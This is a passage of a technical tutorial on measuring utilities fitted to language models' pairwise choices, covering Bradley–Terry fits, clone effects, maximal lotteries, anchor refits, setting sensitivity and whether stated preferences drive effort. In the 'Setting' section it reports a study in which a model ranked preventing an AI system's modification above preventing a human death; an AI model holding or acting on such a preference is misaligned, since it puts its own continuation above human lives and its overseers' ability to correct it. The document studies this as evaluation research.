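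6. **Compare the results with the limit.** The judge passes for one kind of added option if the whole confidence interval for the average shift lies within the limit, and the typical shift after the correction for noise does too. The average alone can be misleading. In the Jev study, labels similar to the right one had an average effect of only 0.01 but a typical effect of about 0.3, because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

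If a judge passes the test with unrelated plans but fails with paraphrases, merging duplicates before asking for scores may be enough. If it fails with most kinds of plans, developers can show it the same list every time and compare utilities only within that list. If the agent's list changes from one outage to the next, they should score each plan separately and measure how much accuracy they lose.

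## Testing whether scores depend on the options used in the fit

Here, "option set" means the options included in one fit. Adding an option to the set or removing one can change the fitted scores, because one set of scores has to account for all the comparisons at once. This can happen even if the judge sees only two options at a time, so that a third can't influence its choice between them.

Suppose a hundred engineers compare three repair plans. Sixty of them rank the plans B, A, C from best to worst, forty rank them A, C, B, and all of them answer according to their ranking. So 60% prefer B to A, 60% prefer B to C, and everybody prefers A to C. If the developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons of A and B alone, B leads by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If they include C, with equally many comparisons for every pair, the score equations are

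$$\sigma(u_A-u_B)+\sigma(u_A-u_C)=0.4+1, \qquad \sigma(u_B-u_A)+\sigma(u_B-u_C)=0.6+0.6,$$

and the solution has A ahead of B by 0.31 and B ahead of C by 1.24. Nobody ranks C first and nobody has changed their mind about A and B, yet the order of A and B has reversed.

| Pair | Engineers' choices | Prediction with all three plans |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

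A beats C more often than B does. Under a Bradley–Terry model, this is evidence that A scores higher than B, and here it outweighs the direct comparisons between A and B. The pooled fit again follows the Borda count, so a developer choosing only between A and B will get an answer that depends on whether the fit includes C.

### What the fit is a compromise between

Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of judgments that favour $i$ over $j$, $n_{ij}$ the number of judgments, and $p_{ij}=\sigma(u_i-u_j)$ the model's prediction. Maximising the likelihood is the same as minimising

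$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left[q_{ij}\ln\frac{q_{ij}}{p_{ij}}+(1-q_{ij})\ln\frac{1-q_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\right].$$

Each bracket is zero if the prediction for that pair is exactly right and positive otherwise. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data are plentiful, one set of scores makes every bracket zero. The weights $n_{ij}$ then don't matter, and any subset of options gives the same differences, provided that comparisons connect them. If the model is wrong, some brackets must stay positive, and the fit makes the errors smaller where $n_{ij}$ is large. The same hundred engineers can therefore produce very different results:

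| Relative number of comparisons (A–B, A–C, B–C) | Fitted result for A and B |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | B leads by 0.41 |
| 5, 1, 1 | B leads by 0.23 |
| 2, 1, 1 | A and B tie |
| 1, 1, 1 | A leads by 0.31 |
| 1, 2, 2 | A leads by 0.76 |
| 1, 5, 1 | A leads by 0.77 |

Collecting more answers in the same proportions only narrows the error bars around whichever compromise the proportions imply.

Real datasets are rarely balanced. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), the votes on Chatbot Arena up to September 2024 covered 129 chatbots but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs (42%). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists unbiased sampling of comparisons among the assumptions behind the Arena's scores. This assumption matters much more when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If the model were exactly right, an uneven choice of pairs would only make some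 scores noisier, as long as nobody discarded votes because of who won.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this assumption is wrong for similar chatbots. Across 1.8 million Arena votes, comparisons between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores predicted. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for models from one lab. The proposed explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ, much as someone comparing $1.01 with $1.00 looks only at the extra cent. If we read the factor as a ratio of log-odds, a new version that leads the old one by 0.20 on the leaderboard (a predicted win rate of 55%) would win about 57% of direct votes. The measured gap between the two versions then depends on what share of their votes came from direct comparisons rather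 than comparisons with other labs' models.

Scores for language models' responses can also depend on which responses are compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that when developers draw the responses to compare from a language model, a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn response. If the model usually writes one kind of answer, each response's score will mostly reflect how well it does against that kind.

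### The same reversal in a trained model

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested an example with the same structure as the three-plan one on a language model. They simulated a population in which three out of five people rank colours in the order blue, red, green and the other two rank them red, green, blue. They drew 2,048 comparisons from this population, trained a reward model on them, and used the reward model to train Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to name a favourite colour. The trained model almost always named blue when the comparisons included only red and blue, but almost always named red when they also included green.

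A fitted lead of 0.31 for red had become near certainty, as happens when the KL penalty is weak. At $\beta = 0.05$, for example, this lead multiplies the odds of red by more than 400. A small error in the difference between two scores can therefore decide the outcome if it changes which option leads.

The researchers trained another copy of the model with self-play preference optimization, a method related to Nash learning, which uses the comparisons directly instead of fitting scores. This copy output blue in both cases. The experiment confirms the arithmetic in a training run, but it used one-word answers and a population chosen to produce the reversal, so it doesn't show how often ordinary preference data would cause a reversal.

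### Maximal lotteries

The second method approximates a *maximal lottery*. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for picking each option. To find a maximal one, we first compute the margin of every option over every other,

$$M_{ij}=P(i\succ j)-P(j\succ i).$$

A lottery $p$ is maximal if it wins or ties on average against every other lottery $q$:

$$\sum_i\sum_j p_i\,q_j\,M_{ij}\ge 0 \quad\text{for all } q.$$

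Among the repair plans, B has a margin of 0.2 over each of A and C, so the maximal lottery always picks B, with or without C. In general, a maximal lottery stays maximal after an option is added if the lottery beats or ties with that option on average.

When majorities form a cycle, a maximal lottery spreads its probability over several options. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on three equally common rankings of the colours that form a symmetric cycle. The model trained by self-play named each colour about a third of the time, while the model trained with a reward model settled on green, though the preferences did not favour it.

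As with Nash learning, these probabilities aren't utilities. The lottery picks B every time whether 51% or 99% of the engineers prefer it to each rival, so developers can't use the probabilities to filter responses with a cut-off or to compute how likely the rewrite must be to work before it is worth trying. An agent that compared two gambles by how often one's outcome would beat the other's could treat a minor failure and a serious one as equally bad compared with success. If everybody prefers a working service both to one with a typo on its status page and to one that has lost its customers' data, both margins are 1. If the preferences formed a cycle, the agent would also have to choose its repair plan at random.

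Many developers lose the sizes of the differences between options more simply, by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit a reward model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the fit then ranks options by how many others they beat by majority. B comes first with or without C, but because B wins every comparison in the modified data, only the prior limits its lead.

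### Clones

Near-duplicate options are the most common cause of accidental imbalance in a dataset. If five of eight repair plans are versions of the same restart, the other three plans' scores depend mostly on how they compare with a restart. Adding an exact copy of C to the three-plan example raises A's lead over B from 0.31 to 0.76, as in the row of the earlier table with twice as many comparisons for A–C and B–C.

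Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would mean for a fit to withstand this. Each option has a position in some space, such as the vector that a language model computes from a text. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding an option within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one has two results:

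- The new option and its neighbour get scores within $\delta$ of each other.
- No existing option's score changes by more than $\delta$.

The definition assumes that the observed choice rates equal those of the whole population. When data are scarce, adding a clone can legitimately change the scores, because comparisons with it provide new information.

They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on large scores doesn't meet this definition. Their counterexample has three groups, making up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, who rank the options $a \succ b \succ c$, $c \succ a \succ b$ and $b \succ c \succ a$ respectively. Choices within each group follow Bradley–Terry. Across the whole population, $a$ beats $b$ 64% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 64% of the time, and $c$ beats $a$ 55% of the time. If we sum each option's win rates, counting a comparison with itself as a half,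 $a$ gets 1.59 and $b$ gets 1.50. Adding an exact copy of $c$ raises $b$ to 2.14 but $a$ only to 2.04. In the fit without the penalty, $a$ scores 0.12 above $b$ before the copy is added and 0.10 below $b$ afterwards.

Their remedy is to give each option a weight $w_i$, the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other option in the dataset. The *weighted maximum-likelihood fit* then minimises

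$$-\sum_{i \ne j} w_i\,w_j\,P(i\succ j)\,\ln\sigma(u_i-u_j)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i w_i\,u_i^2.$$

If three options are at corners of a square, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a clone, a fourth option very close to the third, the weights of the first two become 0.34 and 0.24, and the third and its clone share 0.42. Most of the clone's weight comes from the third option, so the fit hardly changes. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if people's preferences change gradually with distance.

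In their experiment, the language model GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. It also played three groups of judges, with instructions such as "You really like food". The groups' tastes formed a cycle like the one in the counterexample. One dataset of 1,000 comparisons used these three topics, and another added "restaurants" as a near-copy of food. The standard reward model gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. With the weighted fit, the averages stayed about the same across the two datasets.

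The experiment used one prompt and a population designed to be sensitive to clones, so the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is. Each response also appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes many comparisons of every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses first, so each group has enough comparisons.

The weights also depend on the choice of space. In the three-plan example, A leads B exactly when the region closest to C takes up more than a fifth of the space, so drawing the boundaries differently can reverse the order again. For the descriptions of Paris, the researchers used a cube with 1,500 dimensions, and they acknowledge that many of its points may not correspond to reasonable answers. Romance still came first on both datasets when they used a narrower space. The method makes scores stable once developers have decided which responses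 count as similar, but that decision can still determine the scores.

In a maximal lottery, an exact copy of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others. For $a$, $b$ and $c$, the probabilities are about 42%, 15% and 42%, and a copy of $c$ would only share $c$'s 42%. But according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a near-copy can affect the lottery however close it is to the original. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, finds a similar problem with three voting rules that perfect clones don't affect, where perfect clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. With four or more candidates, this guarantee fails as soon as any share of the voters, however small, doesn't rank the two next to each other. In data from Scottish local elections, figure skating and small deliberating groups, though, removing one of two similar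 candidates changed the winner less often the closer they were to perfect clones. Developers who use a clone-proof method therefore still need to test the near-copies in their own data.

### Why pairs are safer than longer lists

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier warning in *RLHF and IIA*. They consider two kinds of message, one preferred by 60% of people and the other by 40%. Nobody cares which message of a given kind they get. Suppose each question offers two messages of the popular kind and one of the other. The popular messages split the 60%, as the two buses split their riders, so each gets 30% of the choices while the third message gets 40%. A reward model that assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives then scores the unpopular kind higher, by $\ln(0.4/0.3)\approx 0.29$. If each question instead offers one message of each kind, the model correctly scores the popular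 kind higher, by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

They reproduced the reversal with answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?". GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. Simulated judges chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, however many answers they saw. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of the test cases. When each training question had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%. This is expected, because three GPT-4 answers that split 70% of the choices get about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%.

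Xu and colleagues concede that the flaw is "not pronounced" with the usual method of fitting a reward model to pairs. This is true in their example because it has only two kinds of message. The popular kind wins 60% of comparisons with the other kind, and messages of the same kind tie, so a Bradley–Terry model fits all pairs exactly and extra copies don't distort the scores. The concession holds only if a single scale can reproduce the pairwise percentages. No single scale can do so for the three repair plans or the descriptions of Paris, which involve three kinds of option, so extra copies can distort the scores there even when the model is fitted to pairs.

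Copies can also matter after a correct fit. Xu and colleagues analyse inclusive learning, a method that scores a message by the log-probability a language model gives it. If the comparisons require each popular message to be 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one, a model with 10 popular messages and 100 unpopular ones produces a popular message only $15/115 \approx 13\%$ of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

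### Refitting with anchor options

The most direct test is to change the option set and see whether the differences between scores change. The two fits must share some options, which we call *anchor options*.

1. Choose 10 to 20 anchors spread over the whole scale, with many comparisons among them and with other options.
2. Divide the other options at random into two halves. Fit each half together with the anchors, using only comparisons among the options included.
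3. In each fit, subtract the anchors' average score from every score, so that both fits have the same zero.
4. For every pair of anchors, compute how much the difference between their scores changes from one fit to the other.
5. Resample the answers about 500 times and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the same split, to get an interval for each change.
6. Repeat everything with new anchors and new halves until every option has served as an anchor.

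The unit needs more care than the zero. If the same judge answered all the questions and both fits use the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, the noise in the judge's answers sets the unit. Developers shouldn't rescale either fit then, because rescaling would hide a result of the test, such as all differences being 30% larger in one fit. A Thurstone model with separate variances leaves the unit free, and some programs set it by making the standard deviation of all scores 1. Adding a disaster to the list then shrinks the differences between the other options. Developers using such a model should divide each fit's scores by the standard deviation of the anchors' scores before comparing them.

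Suppose four of the anchors, P, Q, R and S, have these scores after alignment:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | −1.75 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Second fit | −1.90 | −1.00 | 0.70 | 2.20 |

Both fits put the options in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.99. But R scores 1.0 higher than Q in the first fit and 1.7 higher in the second. This difference matters when an agent can either have R for certain or try for S and get Q if it fails. It should try for S if the chance of success is above 33% according to the first fit, but only if it is above 53% according to the second.

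Correlations are high mainly because the options differ so much. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 across the list and changing the option set shifts each score independently by about 0.3, the old and new scores still have a correlation of 0.99. Yet two options whose scores differ by 0.3 would swap places about a quarter of the time. Developers should therefore report how much the differences between scores change, in the units of the scale, and compare those changes with the largest change that would not affect their decision.

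With 15 anchors there are 105 differences, and about five of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance. To find out how many to expect, developers can simulate answers from a fit to the full list, with the same pairs and the same number of answers, and run the same steps on them. The error bars of a single fit can't replace this test, because they measure the uncertainty for only one mixture of pairs. This is true of both bootstrap intervals and intervals from the sandwich estimator, a formula for standard errors that remains valid when the model is wrong. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) found in simulations that the two kinds of interval were nearly identical. Even if A's lead of 0.31 has a standard error of 0.02, B could lead with a different mixture.

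### Changing the mixture on purpose

Random halves are a weak test on their own because both halves tend to contain the same mix of options. If a third of a long list resembles A, a third resembles B and a third resembles C, both halves will put the A-like options ahead by about the same amount. Leaving out the C-like options would reverse the order. Developers should therefore also refit without whole categories, such as all disasters or all outcomes about money.

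Developers can test the effect of adding an exact copy of an option without collecting new data. The copy has the same effect on the other scores as counting each of that option's comparisons twice, so developers can double the weights of those comparisons and refit, one option at a time. They should justify including the options that change the other scores most. They should then add paraphrases of a few of these options and collect new comparisons, because the judge may not treat a paraphrase as an exact copy.

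Weights can also correct for the number of answers per pair. One fit might count every answer equally, another might give every pair the same total weight, and a third might use the weights for clone robustness. If the score differences agree across fits within their error bars, the mixture of pairs hardly matters. Heavy weights on pairs with few answers make the fit noisier, so each version needs its own bootstrap. If the versions disagree, developers need a reason for the weights they choose, such as matching how often the agent will face each kind of choice. They should publish the list of options and the weights along with the scores.

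For a reward model, the options are the responses in the training data. Developers can train two reward models on different mixtures of responses, for example with and without those from one language model. They can then score the same held-out responses with both models and compare the models' score differences between responses to the same prompt.

### Adaptive sampling

This check matters most when earlier answers determine which pairs the judge sees next. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure favours pairs with close fitted scores and few earlier comparisons. This saves questions if their model is right, but if it is wrong, the early scores affect which pairs get large weights and therefore the final scores. Adding one option can then change the other scores both through its own comparisons and by changing which other pairs the judge sees.

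Concentrating on close pairs also means that long distances on the scale are estimated by adding up short steps. Suppose direct comparisons put two options 2 apart, with ten steps of 0.2 between them. If neighbours on the scale are also similar in content, their comparisons may be more decisive than the scale as a whole implies. With the factor of 1.37 from the Arena, the ten steps would add up to 2.74 instead of 2, and the predicted choice rate would be 94% instead of 88%.

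Refitting or reweighting the stored answers can't reveal all of this, because neither adds pairs that the first run never selected. Developers should repeat the whole data collection at least once, with different random starting pairs and some options removed, and compare the differences between anchors across runs. They should also reserve some comparisons for pairs drawn at random from the full list. If the adaptive scale predicts 94% for the distant pairs in this random sample but the judge's answers give 88%, the scale's long distances are too large.

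## Testing the scores against other wording, other settings and behaviour

Researchers often treat utilities fitted to a language model's choices as a description of the model itself, not just of its answers to one question. If that is right, the utilities should stay the same when the wording changes or when the choice comes up during another task. They should also help predict what the model does.

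### Wording

Mazeika and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by changing one feature of the question at a time:

- **Language:** English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax:** different capitals, punctuation and spacing, or added typing errors.
- **Framing:** for example, asking which option the model prefers or which it would select.
- **Option labels:** "A" and "B", "Red" and "Blue", "1" and "2", and so on.
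- **Preceding text:** a long software engineering log, with code, a fault to repair and the model's own repair.

They fitted utilities to each version and computed the correlation between each pair of versions of the same feature. The correlations were high for all five features and far above those with randomly generated utilities. But that baseline is easy to beat, because any two fits that put an asteroid impact near the bottom and a gift of $500,000 near the top will agree better than random numbers do.

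The researchers also revealed a log in ten stages and tracked the utilities of seven outcomes. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted trends had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these are changes per stage, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 over the whole log, which is a tenth of a scale from −3 to 3.

The measure of agreement was the Pearson correlation. For two sets of utilities $u$ and $v$ with means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$, it is

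$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}}.$$

Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 3 when the questions are in English, and 2, 4 and 8 when they are in Korean. Every difference has doubled and the lowest utility has moved from 0 to 2, but the correlation between the two sets is 1. The correlation formula subtracts each set's mean, which removes the shift, and the doubling cancels because it affects the numerator and the denominator equally.

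An agent that only chooses between gambles over these three outcomes would still make the same choices. But the change matters if the agent asks its user for permission unless one outcome scores at least 1.5 higher than the other. In English, it would ask before choosing the second outcome over the first, but in Korean it would choose without asking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of choosing the second outcome over the first rises from 73% in English to 88% in Korean.

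Developers can find such changes by fitting a straight line through the pairs of utilities, then reporting its slope, which is 2 here, and the typical distance of the points from the line. The unit of a Thurstone model with separate variances is arbitrary, so for that model they should instead compare the choice rates for the same pairs in both versions.

### Setting

The software logs were unrelated to the choices that followed them. In practice, a model often makes value judgments as part of a task, such as choosing which country to praise in an article. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task affects the choice. They gave five language models the same pairs of options in five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script and a neutral setting with only the question. They named the task in a line before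 the options and, in a line after them, told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (word fragments) before choosing.

The researchers' first experiment compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. Each model compared all 105 pairs of countries 20 times in both orders, for every trait and setting. They kept only the answers that named the same country in both orders, about 80% of the total.

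They used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares two settings one pair of countries at a time and then adds up the shifts. For pair $k$, let $x_k$ be the number of times the first country wins in the first setting, $e_k$ the number expected if the setting made no difference, and $v_k$ the variance of $x_k$. In its basic form, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\big(\sum_k (x_k-e_k)\big)^2}{\sum_k v_k}.$$

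Suppose a model picks Brazil over Canada in 17 of 20 answers for a video blog and in 12 of 20 in the neutral setting. If the setting had no effect, we would expect 14.5 wins in each, so Brazil wins 2.5 more than expected for the video blog. Squaring this difference and dividing by its variance, 2.04, gives a statistic of 3.1 for this pair, below the 5% threshold of 3.84. Ten pairs with the same shift would give a combined statistic of 31. But if five of them shifted the other way, the differences would add up to zero, so the test can miss a setting that only changes the order of the countries.

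The researchers also tested paraphrases and temperature on one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how many of its tests were significant. Chance alone would make about 5% of them significant.

| What changed | Significant tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Across all five models, changing the setting had a significant effect in 111 of 300 tests, ranging from 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher in the video blog setting and countries of the Global North higher in the neutral one. Asking a bare question therefore introduces its own bias, and developers shouldn't treat the answers as the model's average opinion.

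For the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities to 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own survival. The rank correlation between pairs of settings averaged 0.96 over the whole list. Yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the order within a single topic could change a lot. For Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the rank correlation among outcomes about human life was only 0.42 between the two settings that differed most. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing the modification of an AI system above preventing a single death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog and for none in the other settings.

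Exchange rates also varied across the five settings. The highest was typically 2.5 times the lowest, though random error alone would produce some spread. The paraphrase test covered only the country rankings, so it doesn't show how much of the variation in utilities is due to the setting.

These findings contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Both studies found high correlations over a varied list of outcomes, and the 0.96 alone would have suggested that the utilities were stable. The disagreement appears among outcomes that are close together. The studies also changed different things. Rewording a question keeps its purpose the same, whereas a school essay and a video blog have different readers and call for different answers. The studies also tested different models, so the wording tests on GPT-4o don't show how Claude Sonnet 4.6 would respond to a translation.

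Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether the setting changes a model's preferences or only its estimate of what the user wants. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model's values are a probability distribution rather than a fixed point. It writes the value a model expresses as $\mathbf{v} = C(P, E)$, where $P$ is what the model learned in training, $E$ is the context and $C$ is the reasoning that connects them. Until somebody specifies $C$, the equation lists the influences but can't predict how far a given utility will move.

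Developers who only need to predict an agent's choices can avoid the question by fitting utilities in the setting where the agent will work. To find out how much the setting matters, they should use several paraphrases within each setting. If a utility difference typically changes by 0.3 between paraphrases and by 0.5 between settings, and the effects of wording and setting are independent, the setting accounts for a typical change of $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$.

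### Choices in free text and in games

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models' answers matched the option with the highest fitted utility in over 60% of cases, compared with 37% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The utilities can be accurate even if the score is only 60%, because Luce's formula predicts that a judge will sometimes pick a lower-ranked option. For example, a judge with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for three paintings picks the best one only 67% of the time. Developers who run this test should compare the score with what their fitted utilities predict. The test does show that the utilities carry over from choosing between two letters to answering in free text. But the model is still only stating a choice, which has no effect on the painting.

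Games come closer to behaviour, because the model's choices affect its own payoff and its partner's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences estimated from standard one-off questions with preferences inferred from strategic games. The models gave more weight to the partner's payoff in the questions than in the games. Every model also gave the environment a high weight in the questions and a much lower one in the games. A developer who predicted play from the questions would have expected more generous behaviour than the models showed.

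### Offering preferred outcomes as rewards

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. The researchers used seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and four lists of 136 to 168 outcomes. One list described saving a number of people of a given religion, another people of a given nationality, and a third animals of a given species. The fourth contained political policies. The researchers fitted a Thurstone scale to each model's pairwise choices on each list, and the scales predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

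They also checked whether fitted utility rose with the number of members saved from the same group. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.9998. This rules out random answers, but a model can pass just by ranking larger numbers above smaller ones.

In the main experiment, the models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote two versions of the same piece, one with a promised outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which version was better, without seeing the promises.

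The judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts and reached a majority for one version in 3,865. The version with the preferred reward won 51.2% of these, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers ran other comparisons to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice the difference.

| First version | Second version | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
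|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly ranked outcome | Treatment at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urgent appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause | No cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the third and fourth comparisons, both versions promised the hospital treatment. The appeal visibly changed the texts. It made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, compared with fewer than 2 words for the preferred reward.

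None of the 28 combinations of model and task in the main result showed a significant benefit. This adds little to the overall figure, because each combination had only about 138 decided pairs, and after correction for 28 tests a win rate needed to reach roughly 64% to be significant. The overall interval is more informative, since it rules out an average win rate above about 54%.

The gap in utility between the rewards averaged 2.2 and went up to 4.2, which is evidence against the rewards having been too similar in value to make a difference. Larger gaps didn't reliably produce more wins, as each additional unit multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. This check is weaker than the main comparison because the models compared the outcomes at a temperature of zero, which leaves little evidence about the sizes of the gaps. Letting the models reason before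 writing essays made no difference either. On a set of programming problems, they solved 58% for a preferred reward, 59% for a low-ranked one and 57% for none.

### Two readings of the result

The utilities may be artefacts of the question format. When a model must answer "A" or "B", its habits of choosing can form a consistent ranking even if they affect nothing else it does. The changes between settings fit this explanation, as does the finding that models value the same difference inconsistently across question formats.

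The utilities predicted free-text answers, and Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate them from the models' internal activity. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal numbers, to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activity as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. Information about the utilities is therefore present before the model answers, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

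The other reading is that the preferences are real but don't drive effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites work by Katarina Slama and colleagues that fits this reading. In that work, models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

An effort test can also fail for a reason that has nothing to do with either reading. Suppose an agent wins with probability $p(e)$ if it makes an effort $e$, which costs it $c(e)$. It should choose the effort that maximises

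$$p(e)\,\big[U(\text{reward}) - U(\text{no reward})\big] - c(e).$$

An agent that doesn't mind effort should do its best for any reward that is better than none, even saving a single jellyfish, so high and low rewards would produce equally good work. This can't fully explain the result, because the models weren't doing their best. An urgent appeal improved their writing considerably, while a highly ranked reward led to no better writing than the hospital treatment.

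The results for harmful causes are harder to interpret. Models did worse work for these causes, so a promised consequence can affect quality. But the researchers chose causes that safety training had probably taught the models to avoid, not the causes each model ranked lowest. Placing the harmful causes on the same utility scale would help show whether low utility or learned refusal explains the worse work. The scale would be predicting effort after all if quality fell as utility fell, but learned refusal would be the better explanation if quality fell only for causes that resemble forbidden requests.

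On the current evidence, the second reading is more plausible for choices that resemble the original questions, and the first becomes more plausible as the task differs more from them. The researchers suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. That is reassuring about a model that might work harder for one nationality than for another, but not about an agent that decides which country gets aid, because it can act on a ranking without extra effort. The researchers also left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.

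Developers should test the kind of behaviour they want to predict. For the repair agent, they could simulate outages, write down which plan the utilities predict for each, and let the agent carry out its choice. If they want to know whether it works more carefully on plans it prefers, they also need a comparison condition known to change the quality of its work, such as an explicit instruction to be thorough. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 55% win rate, they need about 780 decided pairs.
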